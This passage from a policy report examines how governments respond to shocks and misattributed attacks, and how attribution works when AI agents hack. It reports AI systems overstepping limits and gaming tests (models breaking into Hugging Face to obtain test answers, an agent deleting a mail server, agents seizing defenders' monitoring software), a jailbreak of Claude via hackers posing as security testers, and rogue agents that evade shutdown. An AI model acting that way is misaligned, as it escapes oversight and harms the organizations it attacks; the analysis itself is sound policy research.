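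The scale of the harm might instead explain the size of the response. COVID-19 killed about 350,000 Americans in 2020 and drew by far the most money. September 11 killed nearly 3,000 people and drew the next largest response of the five. Nobody died at Three Mile Island, and investigators have confirmed no deaths from the CrowdStrike outage. Ranking the cases by harm therefore puts four of the five in roughly the right order of response, without considering whether an enemy was involved.

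Sputnik is the exception, because it did no damage and still led to two major agencies within a year. It made people expect harm, and expected harm also fits the other cases fairly well. Americans feared more hijackings in 2001, the virus was still spreading when Warp Speed began, and dozens of other reactors were running after Three Mile Island. There was less reason to expect more harm from the CrowdStrike outage, which was nearly over within ten days and whose fault the company could say it had fixed.

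An enemy raises the expectation of further harm, so the two explanations overlap, and five cases can't separate them. The cases are all American, span almost seventy years, and differ from each other in many ways. Warp Speed is still strong evidence against the claim that mobilization requires an enemy, because one case can show that something is possible. But the five cases can't show how much more likely an enemy makes mobilization, which would require a list of comparable shocks chosen without regard to how governments responded.

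An AI accident could resemble the CrowdStrike outage or the early pandemic, depending on whether the damage continues. A faulty update that a company withdraws the same day would probably bring a hearing and an apology. If agents kept spreading from machine to machine, officials would have reason to expect more damage each day, whether or not anyone was to blame.

| | Sputnik, 1957 | September 11, 2001 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | COVID-19, 2020 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
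|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Soviet satellite launch | Terrorist attack | Stuck valve and operators' errors | Virus of disputed origin | Faulty software update |
| Who got the blame | The Soviet Union, and Eisenhower for falling behind | Al-Qaeda | The plant's owner, its operators, the supplier and the NRC | China, and leaders at home | CrowdStrike, and Delta for its slow recovery |
| First new institution | Science adviser in five weeks, ARPA in four months | White House office in four weeks | Inquiry in two weeks, industry institute in about nine months | Task force a month after the first reports from China, Warp Speed in May | None |
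| Money | About $340 million for NASA at its start, roughly $1 billion for education | $40 billion in three days, far more later | Little new federal money, about $1 billion for cleanup | More than $30 billion for vaccines, more than $2 trillion in relief | No large new sum |
| Agency in charge | The Pentagon for military research, NASA for civilian space | White House office, then the Department of Homeland Security | NRC, with FEMA outside the plants | Health department and Pentagon together | None for the software itself |
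| What lasted | DARPA and NASA | The new department, airport screeners and most of the Patriot Act | Resident inspectors, a stronger NRC chairman and the industry institute | The vaccines, but not the partnership | The companies' own technical changes |

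## What happens when a foreign enemy is blamed wrongly?

Governments respond to the enemy they believe is responsible, and they are sometimes wrong. Misattribution means blaming an actor for an event it did not cause. If it can bring the same rapid increase in funding and government powers as a real attack, an AI accident could lead to a security mobilization simply because enough people mistook it for an attack.

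### The battleship *Maine*

The American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbor on February 15, 1898, killing 266 of the 354 men aboard. Cubans were fighting for independence from Spain, and President McKinley had sent the ship three weeks earlier, after riots in the city, to protect Americans. Spanish officials helped rescue the survivors. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battleship Maine*, their help calmed the first suspicions of an attack, and the captain, Charles Sigsbee, telegraphed Washington that the public should suspend judgment.

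*How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed* (Rickover, 1976) recounts that many naval officers suspected an accident. Warships often stored coal, which can catch fire by itself, next to the magazines that held their gunpowder. Philip Alger, the Navy's leading ordnance expert, told a newspaper that he knew of no mine or torpedo that had ever set off a ship's magazine, whereas a bunker fire on another American ship had nearly done so. Theodore Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the navy, complained that Alger was taking the "Spanish side". Roosevelt's superior, John Long, noticed that people who wanted to stay out of Cuba blamed an accident, while those who wanted to intervene blamed Spain.

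The Navy turned down a Spanish request for a joint investigation and convened a court of three naval officers. Navy divers could barely see in the filthy water, but they found that part of the keel had buckled upward into an inverted V. The court asked only one technical expert whether an explosion inside the ship could have done this, and he found it hard to imagine. On March 21 the court concluded that a submarine mine had set off the magazines, but reported that it had no evidence of who was responsible.

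Others had already named Spain. Two days after the explosion, William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* blamed an enemy's "infernal machine" (Fisher 2009, *Destruction of the Maine (1898)*). Military preparations also began before the court's verdict, though by then Washington knew it was leaning toward a mine. On March 7 the Navy's ordnance chief ordered $4 million worth of ammunition, more than half of what his bureau had expected to spend in the whole next fiscal year. On March 8 and 9 the House and Senate unanimously voted $50 million for defense. Congress authorized force on April 20, in a resolution that mentioned the destruction of the ship, and declared war five days later. By the end of the year Spain had given up Cuba and ceded Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines to the United States.

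In 1911 Army engineers exposed the wreck of the USS Maine, and a second naval board again blamed a mine, though in a different place. For Admiral Hyman Rickover's 1976 study, explosion specialists Ib Hansen and Robert Price reexamined the 1911 photographs. They argued that a mine close enough to set off the magazine would have mangled the bottom plates, which had instead bent smoothly. They concluded that the explosion began inside the ship, probably when a fire in a coal bunker heated the gunpowder stored next to it.

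Engineers working for the National Geographic Society disagreed in 1998. They calculated that a bunker fire could have made the powder hot enough to ignite within four hours, but they thought a mine was more likely because a plate was bent inward. Some analysts at their firm dissented. The Naval History and Heritage Command considers the cause unsettled, though the evidence for a mine is weak.

Even if a mine did sink the *Maine*, nobody has shown that the Spanish government laid it. The American consul general in Havana, Fitzhugh Lee, was almost certain that there had been a mine and that Spain's government was innocent. Congress went to war with Spain even though no investigator had tied the country to the explosion.

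The mistake's effect is less clear. The United States and Spain were already close to war over Cuba, and the Navy's historians describe the sinking as a catalyst for the war, not its cause. Rickover thought there was a slim chance that a better inquiry would have prevented the war. Still, belief in a Spanish attack seems to have sped up mobilization much as a real attack would have.

### The anthrax letters

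In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. Each note carried the date of the September 11 attacks and the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great", as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) shows.

Officials were fairly careful in public, according to *U.S. Under Anthrax Attack; Bioterror Source Unknown* (Whitehair, 2001). Attorney General John Ashcroft said he could neither rule out nor establish a link to September 11. The White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, said either a foreign state or a single microbiologist with a doctorate might be responsible.

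On October 16, 2001, ABC News published *Anthrax Evidence Points to State Sponsor* (Matsumoto, 2001), which relied partly on a former chief of the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq. ABC also reported that the anthrax powder contained bentonite, a mineral that Iraq had used in its biological weapons program. Federal officials denied this on October 29, and CBS News later reported that no test had ever suggested the powder contained bentonite.

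The public suspected Iraq anyway. Becker's *A Secondary Analysis of U.S. Public Opinion Polls* cites a Fox News poll, taken in the days after that denial, in which 61% of registered voters thought Saddam Hussein was likely involved. In a Time/CNN poll a week later, 75% of adults thought he was probably responsible for at least some of the anthrax incidents. By December, months of searching had turned up no Iraqi connection, and officials were saying the source was most likely domestic (*Iraq not behind anthrax*, Dawn, 2001, summarizing *The New York Times*).

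Civilian biodefense spending rose from well under $1 billion in fiscal year 2001 to about $4 billion the next year. In 2004 Congress created Project BioShield, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for vaccines and drugs against biological and other unconventional weapons. Most of this growth came after officials had begun to look for an American culprit, so it did not depend on blaming Iraq. Fear of another attack was necessary, though, and al-Qaeda had just killed thousands of people, so we can't use the anthrax letters to isolate the effect of a mistaken belief.

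The FBI's investigation took almost seven years and 600,000 hours of work. For a time it focused on the wrong American, Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher. In 2007 genetic tests led investigators to a flask of anthrax spores at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, a scientist there, had created and maintained the batch. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The U.S. Department of Justice closed the case in 2010, concluding that Ivins had mailed the letters alone.

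Ivins died before a trial, so no jury weighed the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic tests were consistent with the flask being the source, but some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently, and laboratories had not all prepared their comparison samples the same way. The committee also called for a fuller review of faint and inconsistent traces of the same strain at an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax. It did not assess the rest of the FBI's case and took no position on Ivins's guilt.

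Iraq's supposed anthrax remained politically useful after suspicion that Iraq had sent the 2001 anthrax letters had faded. When Secretary of State Colin Powell made the case against Saddam at the United Nations in February 2003, he didn't blame Iraq for the letters, but he held up a small vial and reminded his audience how little anthrax it had taken to shut down the Senate.

### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998 intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified Pentagon computer systems. Officials called the episode Solar Sunrise, and the National Security Archive (2023), a research group at George Washington University, has published many of the records. The United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf because Iraq had blocked weapons inspections, and the intruders had passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq.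 Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre called the intrusions the most organized and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen.

Hamre did not announce that Iraq was responsible. DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* quotes him as saying that after about a week officials were convinced it was probably hackers, though the overseas link left them unsure. On February 25 agents searched two homes in California. Two teenagers confessed in front of their parents and told the agents about an accomplice in Israel, according to FBI records.

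The reorganization continued after officials learned that no foreign government was behind the intrusions. The FBI had started the National Infrastructure Protection Center in February, during the intrusions, and President Clinton signed a directive in May to expand it. Officials reasoned that if teenagers could do this, a capable state could do far more. A government exercise in 1997 had already exposed many of the same weaknesses.

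The response was small. In October 1999 the center had 79 FBI employees and 28 people from other agencies. It still counts against the claim that mobilization needs a foreign adversary to blame, because everyone involved knew the culprits were teenagers when Clinton signed the directive. It also fits the idea that governments respond to expected harm, since the teenagers had shown how easy the next attack would be.

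### Saddam Hussein and September 11

Two days after the September 11 attacks, a Time/CNN poll found that 78% of Americans thought Saddam Hussein was probably involved, though he was not. Around the first anniversary, several polls still found that a majority believed he was, and many commentators concluded that the Bush administration had misled the public.

Althaus and Largio (2004), in *When Osama Became Saddam*, disputed the claim that the Bush administration created the belief that Saddam Hussein was involved in the September 11 attacks. They found that the belief had been even more common in the months before Bush began arguing for war, so his administration inherited it. They also found that question wording had inflated the poll numbers, according to the University of Illinois. When a pollster suggests a suspect, people can agree even if they would never have named him themselves.

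Gershkoff and Kushner (2005), in *Shaping Public Opinion*, put more weight on what officials said. They analyzed Bush's speeches from September 2001 to May 2003 and found that he never publicly connected Saddam to Osama bin Laden. But they argued that the way he moved between the two subjects almost compelled listeners to infer a link. They attributed the high public support for the Iraq war to Bush's success in presenting it as an extension of the war on terror.

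The two studies are compatible, because one explains where the belief came from and the other explains how officials used it. Suspicion of Saddam and some support for removing him came first. In a November 2001 Gallup poll, about three-quarters of Americans favored sending troops to remove him. But public demand did not force the war. Support for an invasion had dropped to just over half by the summer of 2002, while officials were avoiding bin Laden's name and linking Saddam more often to terrorism. The belief about September 11 was also only one source of support for the war. The administration's main public argument was that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which also proved false.

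Some officials also kept the question open after the evidence had weakened. Benen, a political blogger, quotes Vice President Dick Cheney as saying in December 2001 that it was "pretty well confirmed" that the lead hijacker had met Iraqi intelligence officials. Eight days later, Czech police said they had no evidence of such a meeting in Prague (Green (2001), in *Iraq link to Sept 11 attack and anthrax is ruled out*). Cheney still treated Saddam's involvement in the attacks as an open question in September 2003, though Bush said that month that there was no evidence of it. In 2007, one in three Americans still believed Saddam was involved, according to a poll cited in Benen (2007), in *Confusion still reigns on Iraq, 9/11*.

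### Would the same mistakes happen with AI?

Much of what went wrong in these cases happened because, long before investigators could check, Americans suspected countries they already regarded as enemies, and because officials had reasons not to wait. In March 1898, for example, a naval strategy board that included Roosevelt pressed for the *Maine* findings because Spanish torpedo boats were about to cross the Atlantic.

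Rickover compared the *Maine* with the French battleship *Jena*, which blew up in a French port in 1907, at a time of international calm. The French investigation was much more thorough than either American inquiry into the *Maine*, and the explosion did not lead to war. Rickover doubted that the 1898 court would have blamed a mine if the *Maine* had suffered the same damage in an American port.

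The Navy also had a stake in the finding. Blaming a mine would clear the ship's designers, its coal suppliers and its captain, who was allowed to attend the hearings and question witnesses. An AI developer would be in a similar position after a blackout. It would hold most of the records, and it would look much better if a foreign intelligence service had tampered with its agents than if its engineers had misconfigured a test.

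Hostility toward China would make it an obvious suspect, and some technical clues could mislead investigators. In the 2001 anthrax case, investigators identified the strain within weeks, but laboratories around the world had samples of it. The name of an AI model could be just as weak a clue. Chinese companies publish many popular open-weight models, so an American criminal could use one to do damage, and an agent that nobody directed could do damage while running on one. Culprits can also plant clues, as the writer of the anthrax letters did by posing as a Muslim extremist. Hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea left code that resembled North Korean work, but the United States later charged Russian military officers with the attack.

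Slow investigations would be less of a problem in some AI accidents. If a company's own agents caused a blackout and its logs survived, investigators might have the answer in days. Agents spread over hijacked machines in several countries could take much longer to trace. Digital records are also easy to copy, so outside experts can check them independently. After the USS Maine sank in 1898, the evidence lay at the bottom of Havana harbor, and the Navy ignored outside experts who could have helped.

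Pressure to act would be intense if the damage continued, but the players in RAND's exercises recognized that acting does not always require naming a culprit. The pressure to name a country would come mainly from people who wanted to punish one.

### What correction changed

| Case | Country suspected | When doubt or correction came | What had already happened | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
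| *Maine* | Spain | Doubts within days, Rickover's study in 1976 | War and the transfer of territory | Puerto Rico and Guam are still American |
| Anthrax letters | Iraq | Officials favored a domestic source by December 2001 | New criminal penalties for possessing biological agents | Biodefense programs, which kept growing |
| Solar Sunrise | Iraq | Within four weeks | The FBI had started its new center | The center, later moved into the Department of Homeland Security |
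| September 11 | Iraq | Bush's statement in September 2003, an official commission in 2004 | The invasion of Iraq | American troops stayed until 2011 |

Correcting the mistake changed very little in any of these cases, partly because the correction often came too late. The fighting with Spain ended in less than four months, and Rickover's study came 78 years later. Where the correction came early, officials had other reasons to continue mobilizing. Pentagon computers were still easy to break into after the FBI caught the teenagers, and somebody else could still mail anthrax.

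Punishment is riskier than protection when the culprit is uncertain, because war or sanctions make sense only if the government has the right country, and the damage is hard to reverse. Legal powers granted because of the mistake can also outlast it and be used for other purposes. The Trump administration cited the 2002 authorization for the Iraq war when it killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, and Congress did not repeal it until December 2025.

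## How would officials respond if the attacker might be an AI acting alone?

A government needs to know who is responsible for an attack before it can safely punish anyone, and AI agents make that harder to establish. As in the blackout example, the same intrusion could come from a foreign intelligence service, a company's faulty test or agents that nobody is directing.

### From a misbehaving computer to a public accusation

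Investigations usually start when a computer does something it shouldn't, and investigators first ask whether anyone intended it. A missile may miss, for example, because of a software bug or because an operator aimed it at a shadow. Lin (2016) explains in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that investigators normally ask who is responsible only after concluding that there was foul play. They can sometimes conclude this without a suspect, because some behavior so rarely has an innocent cause that they presume malice.

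The next step is to trace the machines. Lin illustrates this with a hypothetical attack on a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. Its records show traffic from an internet address in Arkansas. Investigators subpoena the internet provider for the customer's name, get a search warrant, and find that the machine belongs to Karen, who is 84. An attacker has hijacked it, and the malicious software on it keeps contacting a computer in Greece. The trace can fail, for instance if the provider has already deleted its records. If the Greek authorities refuse to help, American investigators may have to hack into the machine in Greece.

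Investigators can identify the right machine without knowing who was using it, just as they can identify the car that hit a pedestrian without knowing who was driving. They need other evidence, including the attacker's habits and secret intelligence. In Lin's story, mainly Chinese hackers have used this malicious software, and someone called George has asked about security at the San Francisco site in a private Chinese forum that American spies have infiltrated. George is the attacker and a Chinese citizen, but he belongs to a Russian crime group whose boss recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence. The friend complained about the San Francisco site, though neither of them mentioned hacking. Whether Russia is responsible is largely a legal and political judgment that better forensic work would not settle.

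American investigators follow much the same steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025). They study the attacker's methods and software, then the servers that controlled the attack, then the likely motive and any outside reports. They test competing explanations and state their level of confidence in the answer. High confidence means they have no reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing but other explanations are possible. Low confidence means the evidence points to one actor but has significant gaps.

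The government can accuse someone in several ways. The Congressional Research Service considers a court's guilty verdict the most authoritative, followed by an indictment and then an official's statement. It ranks security firms' claims lower, partly because the firms usually can't see classified intelligence, and treats a victim's own accusation as conjecture. The process can be slow. In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage across 65 countries. The White House blamed Russia within eight months, but prosecutors did not indict six Russian military intelligence officers until October 2020. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the prosecutors' evidence, which included code from the same group's earlier operations and servers that overlapped with those of a 2016 intrusion,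 though no single clue would have been enough.

### When agents do the hacking

AI agents weaken the evidence at almost every step, starting with the attacker's habits. Hacking groups tend to reuse tools and methods, so analysts learn to recognize them. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could copy these habits. The researchers gave a commercial AI model the publicly documented profiles of five groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, and had it attack simulated networks defended by AI. The agents broke into the simulated company network in all ten attempts. In each run, 55% to 80% of their techniques appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating. The researchers concluded that investigators could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups.

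The researchers measured the resemblance against a public catalog, but an intelligence agency would have more evidence, such as its own records or a source inside the group. In eight of the ten company attacks, the agents also took over the defenders' monitoring software, although no group's profile called for it. Analysts may therefore learn to recognize which model carried out an attack even when they can't tell who sent it.

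*How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of a network intrusion in which the logs show an agent identifying itself as a version of Claude, which any Anthropic customer could have sent. The paper argues that nobody can ask whether a human did something wrong until investigators connect an agent to a person or company.

Evidence for that connection often exists, but the victim can see only what the agent did, while the company hosting the model has the logs that show which account was using it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not identify the model or its owner, and the culprit was identified only when the company's investigation connected with OpenAI's.

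Chocron and colleagues propose a way to join the two sets of records. An authorized investigator would plant an unusual phrase, such as an odd reference number, where the agent will read it. AI companies would then search their logs for the phrase within a short period. Because attackers could filter out strange phrases, the researchers also tried hiding the signal in the subject and style of a web page or conversation, which an agent must take in to do its job.

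This works only if AI companies cooperate and the agent runs on a company's servers. An open-weight model running on private machines leaves no logs with any AI company. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, consider sophisticated attacks with such models even more worrying than ones that use hosted models. They also note that attackers are already dividing their work among several models and companies, so that no single company sees enough of it.

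One of their remedies is a digital ID that agents would present when they deal with power companies and other critical infrastructure. This would have helped with the faulty grid test in the blackout example, because the utilities could have seen at once whose agents were sending commands. The undirected agents would probably have had a stolen ID or no valid one, though a missing ID would at least have been a warning.

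Motive is also less useful as evidence. Investigators ask who would want to attack a particular target, but an agent may attack it for a reason no person would think of, such as finding the answers to a test. The possibility of an agent acting alone also complicates Lin's first step, deciding whether there was foul play. Stolen passwords normally indicate a criminal or a spy, but an agent can steal passwords without anyone wanting it to. An investigator who presumes malice will then look for an enemy who does not exist.

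Sometimes investigators know everyone involved and still can't say who is responsible. According to Nguyen in *Scaling Intelligence*, an AI agent at Meta posted wrong advice on an internal forum in March 2026 without its operator's approval, and an employee who followed it exposed sensitive data for nearly two hours. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone else asked it to, and warns that responsibility becomes even more diffuse when agents set off one another's actions.

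Legal attribution may be simpler if the AI agents belong to a state. Under international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, so Malik and colleagues argue that if a military command fielded the system, it doesn't matter who or what carried out the operation. A government could not escape responsibility by saying its agents had exceeded their orders. Convicting a commander is harder because it depends on what the commander knew or should have known, and a fast-moving agent may give no warning before it does harm.

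The rule for private groups is much stricter. In a case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that financing, equipping and helping to plan a group's operations was not enough to make a state responsible for the group's acts. On that test, the United States would probably not be responsible for attacks by agents that had escaped from an American company, though other governments could complain that it had failed to prevent them. China could say the same about agents that had escaped from a Chinese company, but American officials might not believe it.

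### Anthropic's accusation against China

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code agent to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September, spent ten days mapping it while banning accounts and notifying victims, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The hackers got Claude to help by posing as employees of security firms testing defenses.

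Anthropic estimated that its AI, Claude, did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing a way to exploit it, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Claude also slowed the hackers down by exaggerating its findings and sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

The hackers delegated 80% to 90% of the labor to AI, but they remained responsible for the operation. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, and decided which data to keep. James Corera, a cybersecurity expert at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said that "human orchestration still anchors key elements" of such operations. For attribution, therefore, this was an ordinary espionage case, even though AI made the spies unusually productive.

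The evidence that the spies were Chinese is not public, so outsiders cannot check it. According to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its finding but did not explain how it had identified the hackers or name the targets. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson criticized "accusations made without evidence". Anthropic may well be right, since it could examine the hackers' own accounts, which most security firms never see. But it accused a state, which security firms have generally avoided doing, instead giving hacking groups code names.

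The table compares the campaign with a case like the undirected agents in the blackout example.

| | The 2025 campaign, by Anthropic's account | Agents with no operator |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets | Human operators | The agents |
| Who approved the main steps | Human operators | Nobody |
| Motive | Espionage | A leftover task, or one that nobody can reconstruct |
| Who has the best records | Anthropic, because the hackers used its service | The developer until the escape, then the owners of many scattered machines |
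| Whom a government could accuse | A foreign state | The developer, or nobody |

An attack by an AI acting alone could look much the same to victims as one by a foreign adversary using AI, at least for the first few days. Both would involve fast, automated intrusions at many organizations and could involve an American model. An AI company would hold the records that distinguish them, but it might not yet know that its model was involved.

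### RAND's attack with no known author

Smith and colleagues built their RAND exercise around this uncertainty. They ran the scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times over two months starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

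Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The organizers invited officials from the defense, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. The groups differed widely in experience. All 11 players in the fourth run had worked in government, while 9 of the 12 in the third were junior analysts.

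In the first half of the game, players learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was behind the attack. The second half began a week later in the game's timeline, when players received confirmation that AI agents had carried out the attack without anyone controlling them. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

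Every group discussed whether China was involved. Their choice between preempting China and asking for its help depended on the answer, and Smith and colleagues observe that doing both at once would be very hard. Players said a Chinese attack would be an act of war.

This is more dangerous because officials suspected China in the first week and learned about the agents in the second. If they had already sent warships toward Taiwan, they would have been asking for help from a government preparing to fight them. Punishing a suspect too early could therefore remove the help that would best address the actual problem, which is worse than only punishing the wrong party.

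Players favored some measures no matter who was to blame, and Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses. These responses included protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centers, planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles, and strengthening the cyberdefenses of military systems, especially those that commanders use to communicate.

These steps are "no-regret" only in the sense that they do not depend on finding the culprit, and they would still be hard to carry out. In every group, players doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable machines at scale, and they did not know which ones to switch off first. Private companies own most of these systems, and foreign manufacturers built many of them. Players also worried about the economic damage from emergency shutdowns.

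Players feared another attack before they knew whether they had a human enemy, and that fear pushed them toward aggressive measures. They said that if they were unsure whether more attacks were coming, they would favor a stronger response and more preventive action, even if it was disruptive. The expectation of further harm also mattered in the historical cases.

Once the players knew that the agents were acting alone, all four groups wanted to counterattack rather than leave the matter to regulators. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted international cooperation, a back channel to China set up before any crisis, and rules of engagement for fighting a program. In two of the groups, some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared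 that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

Players also worried that China or another state would exploit the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter that. So officials could seek military funding and deployments because of foreign governments even if they knew that none of them had caused an attack.

The results support the form claim more than the necessity claim, since players wanted a vast response to an enemy that was not foreign, and learning who was responsible mostly changed the direction of that response. Besides having no Congress to persuade, the exercise has other limits as evidence. The scenario was so extreme that almost any official would favor emergency action. RAND had also invited players to an exercise about advanced AI, which gave them a reason to suspect AI agents that real officials might not have. And players learned for certain who was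 responsible after a week, whereas real investigators might spend months arguing about incomplete logs.

The method also limits the findings, because Smith and colleagues worked from notes of the discussions, did not report how many players favored each option, and changed the scenario slightly between runs. They present the exercise as a way to discover which questions officials would ask and which tools they would lack, and it is more persuasive on those points. Players wanted a quick way to find out who owned an AI agent and whether it had attacked by accident, but they did not think the government had one.

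### Exercises in Europe and Washington

RAND's European branch found some of the same gaps in later games in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In the scenario, criminals used a fictional model, FlowGPT, to launch large numbers of cyberattacks, and then an equally capable open-weight model appeared with few safeguards.

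People carried out these attacks, but officials would face the same difficulties with agents acting alone. The officials had not agreed in advance on what counts as a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was and relied on its developer for information. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, the fictional government had publicly funded the developer. Unlike blaming a foreign power, acting against the company would have meant admitting the government's own failure and damaging a national asset.

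A simulation in Washington on April 8, 2025, came closer to the ambiguous case. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, gave participants uncertain intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory. Later in the game, signs of foreign interference emerged, and it appeared that China might have developed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Participants played foreign governments, including China's, and American agencies such as the CIA.

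The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) gives only general conclusions and does not include whether the teams began to blame China when the signs of interference appeared. The organizers judged that current crisis-response models may be unable to cope with the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies.

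### Can an AI system be the enemy?

RAND's players talked about the escaped agents much as they would about a hostile army. If the public and Congress did the same, agents acting alone could set off the kind of mobilization that usually follows a foreign attack.

The case for treating an AI system as an enemy starts with its abilities. In *When AI Agents Attack*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue that cybersecurity has always assumed a human adversary and that this assumption is breaking down. They list the abilities that could make an AI system a "persistent cyber actor": setting up its own infrastructure, coordinating many copies of itself, obtaining money and computing power, and avoiding shutdown. A system with these abilities would keep causing harm after its developer tried to switch it off. It would also threaten every country that relies on computers,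 so rival governments would have a common interest in stopping it.

Some politicians already speak of AI systems as culprits. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), published by Rep. Lieu's office after the Hugging Face break-in, described the models as going rogue and said that if a human had done the same thing, "it would be a felony". The comparison makes the models sound like criminals, although a felony generally requires a guilty mind and no court treats software as having one.

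Leah Siskind, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, rejects this way of talking. Siskind argues in The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) that AI models "are not forces of nature". In the OpenAI case, people reduced the models' safety limits for the test, designed the closed environment the models escaped from, and gave them a tool they could use to reach the internet. Others could have reviewed and prevented each of these decisions. Siskind accuses AI companies of describing break-outs as something that happened to them, which draws attention away from their own choices.

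Even an AI agent's apparently hostile goal may come from a person. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* compares AI agents to genies that grant wishes literally. If a company tells an agent to maximize profits, the agent might conclude that it should get rid of regulatory oversight. On this view, the threat comes from a poorly considered instruction rather than an enemy.

Siskind's argument is strongest when an incident is recent and its developer is known. OpenAI could say who had set up the test, and lawmakers could ask why. The argument weakens as agents move further from the people who made them. Suppose strangers have modified an open-weight model several times, and an agent running on it has been earning money and renting its own servers for a year. Every step still began with somebody's decision, but no one person's decision explains the attack. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds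 that an agent's owner could die while the agent keeps running, or hide behind anonymous shell companies, so that a search for someone responsible "may prove futile".

An event that can be traced to human decisions can also have an enemy behind it. Airport screeners and intelligence agencies made mistakes before September 11, but al-Qaeda was still the enemy because its members chose to attack. The disagreement about AI is over whether an agent's choices count in the same way. If they do, an escaped agent is a culprit even if the people responsible for it were negligent, just as an employee who turns to crime is a culprit even if the employer was negligent. If they don't, only the people responsible for the agent are to blame, as the operators of a dam would be if it burst.

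Officials can act without settling that question. When a tiger escapes from a badly run zoo, the police hunt the tiger and prosecutors investigate the zoo. Similarly, after the blackout, one group of officials would track down the undirected agents while another examined the developer. Neither Siskind's argument nor the opposing one is a reason to skip either job.

Politicians would still find an AI system a poor substitute for a foreign enemy in some ways. They can threaten a hostile state with sanctions or war, but an AI agent may have nothing it wants to keep. RAND's players asked for an analysis of the rogue agent's psychology because they did not know what it wanted or how to communicate with it. Naming the enemy would also be awkward, since a model's name usually identifies its maker. A president who declared war on a well-known American model would be attacking the reputation of a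 company with customers throughout the government. Congress can justify building weapons by pointing to a foreign rival, but an agent that threatens everyone is a reason to cooperate with that rival, which may be harder to sell to voters.

The hunt for the agents could also weaken the push to punish the company. RAND's players pointed out that most AI talent is in the private sector and that the government would probably need the laboratories' help to understand a rogue system. The developer's engineers would know the escaped model best, and officials who depended on them would have a reason to postpone fines and prosecutions until the emergency was over, when the public might have lost interest.

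## What did Washington do when American AI models broke into companies in 2026?

In the second half of 2026, American AI models broke into other organizations' computers. No foreign government had sent them, and the companies that built them publicly admitted the break-ins. The blackout is invented and RAND's crisis was a game, so these break-ins are the closest thing yet to a real test of how Washington responds to an AI event without an adversary. It is a mild test, because nobody died and the known damage was small.

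### The break-ins

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking skills. The models, one of them unreleased, were trying to get the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident".

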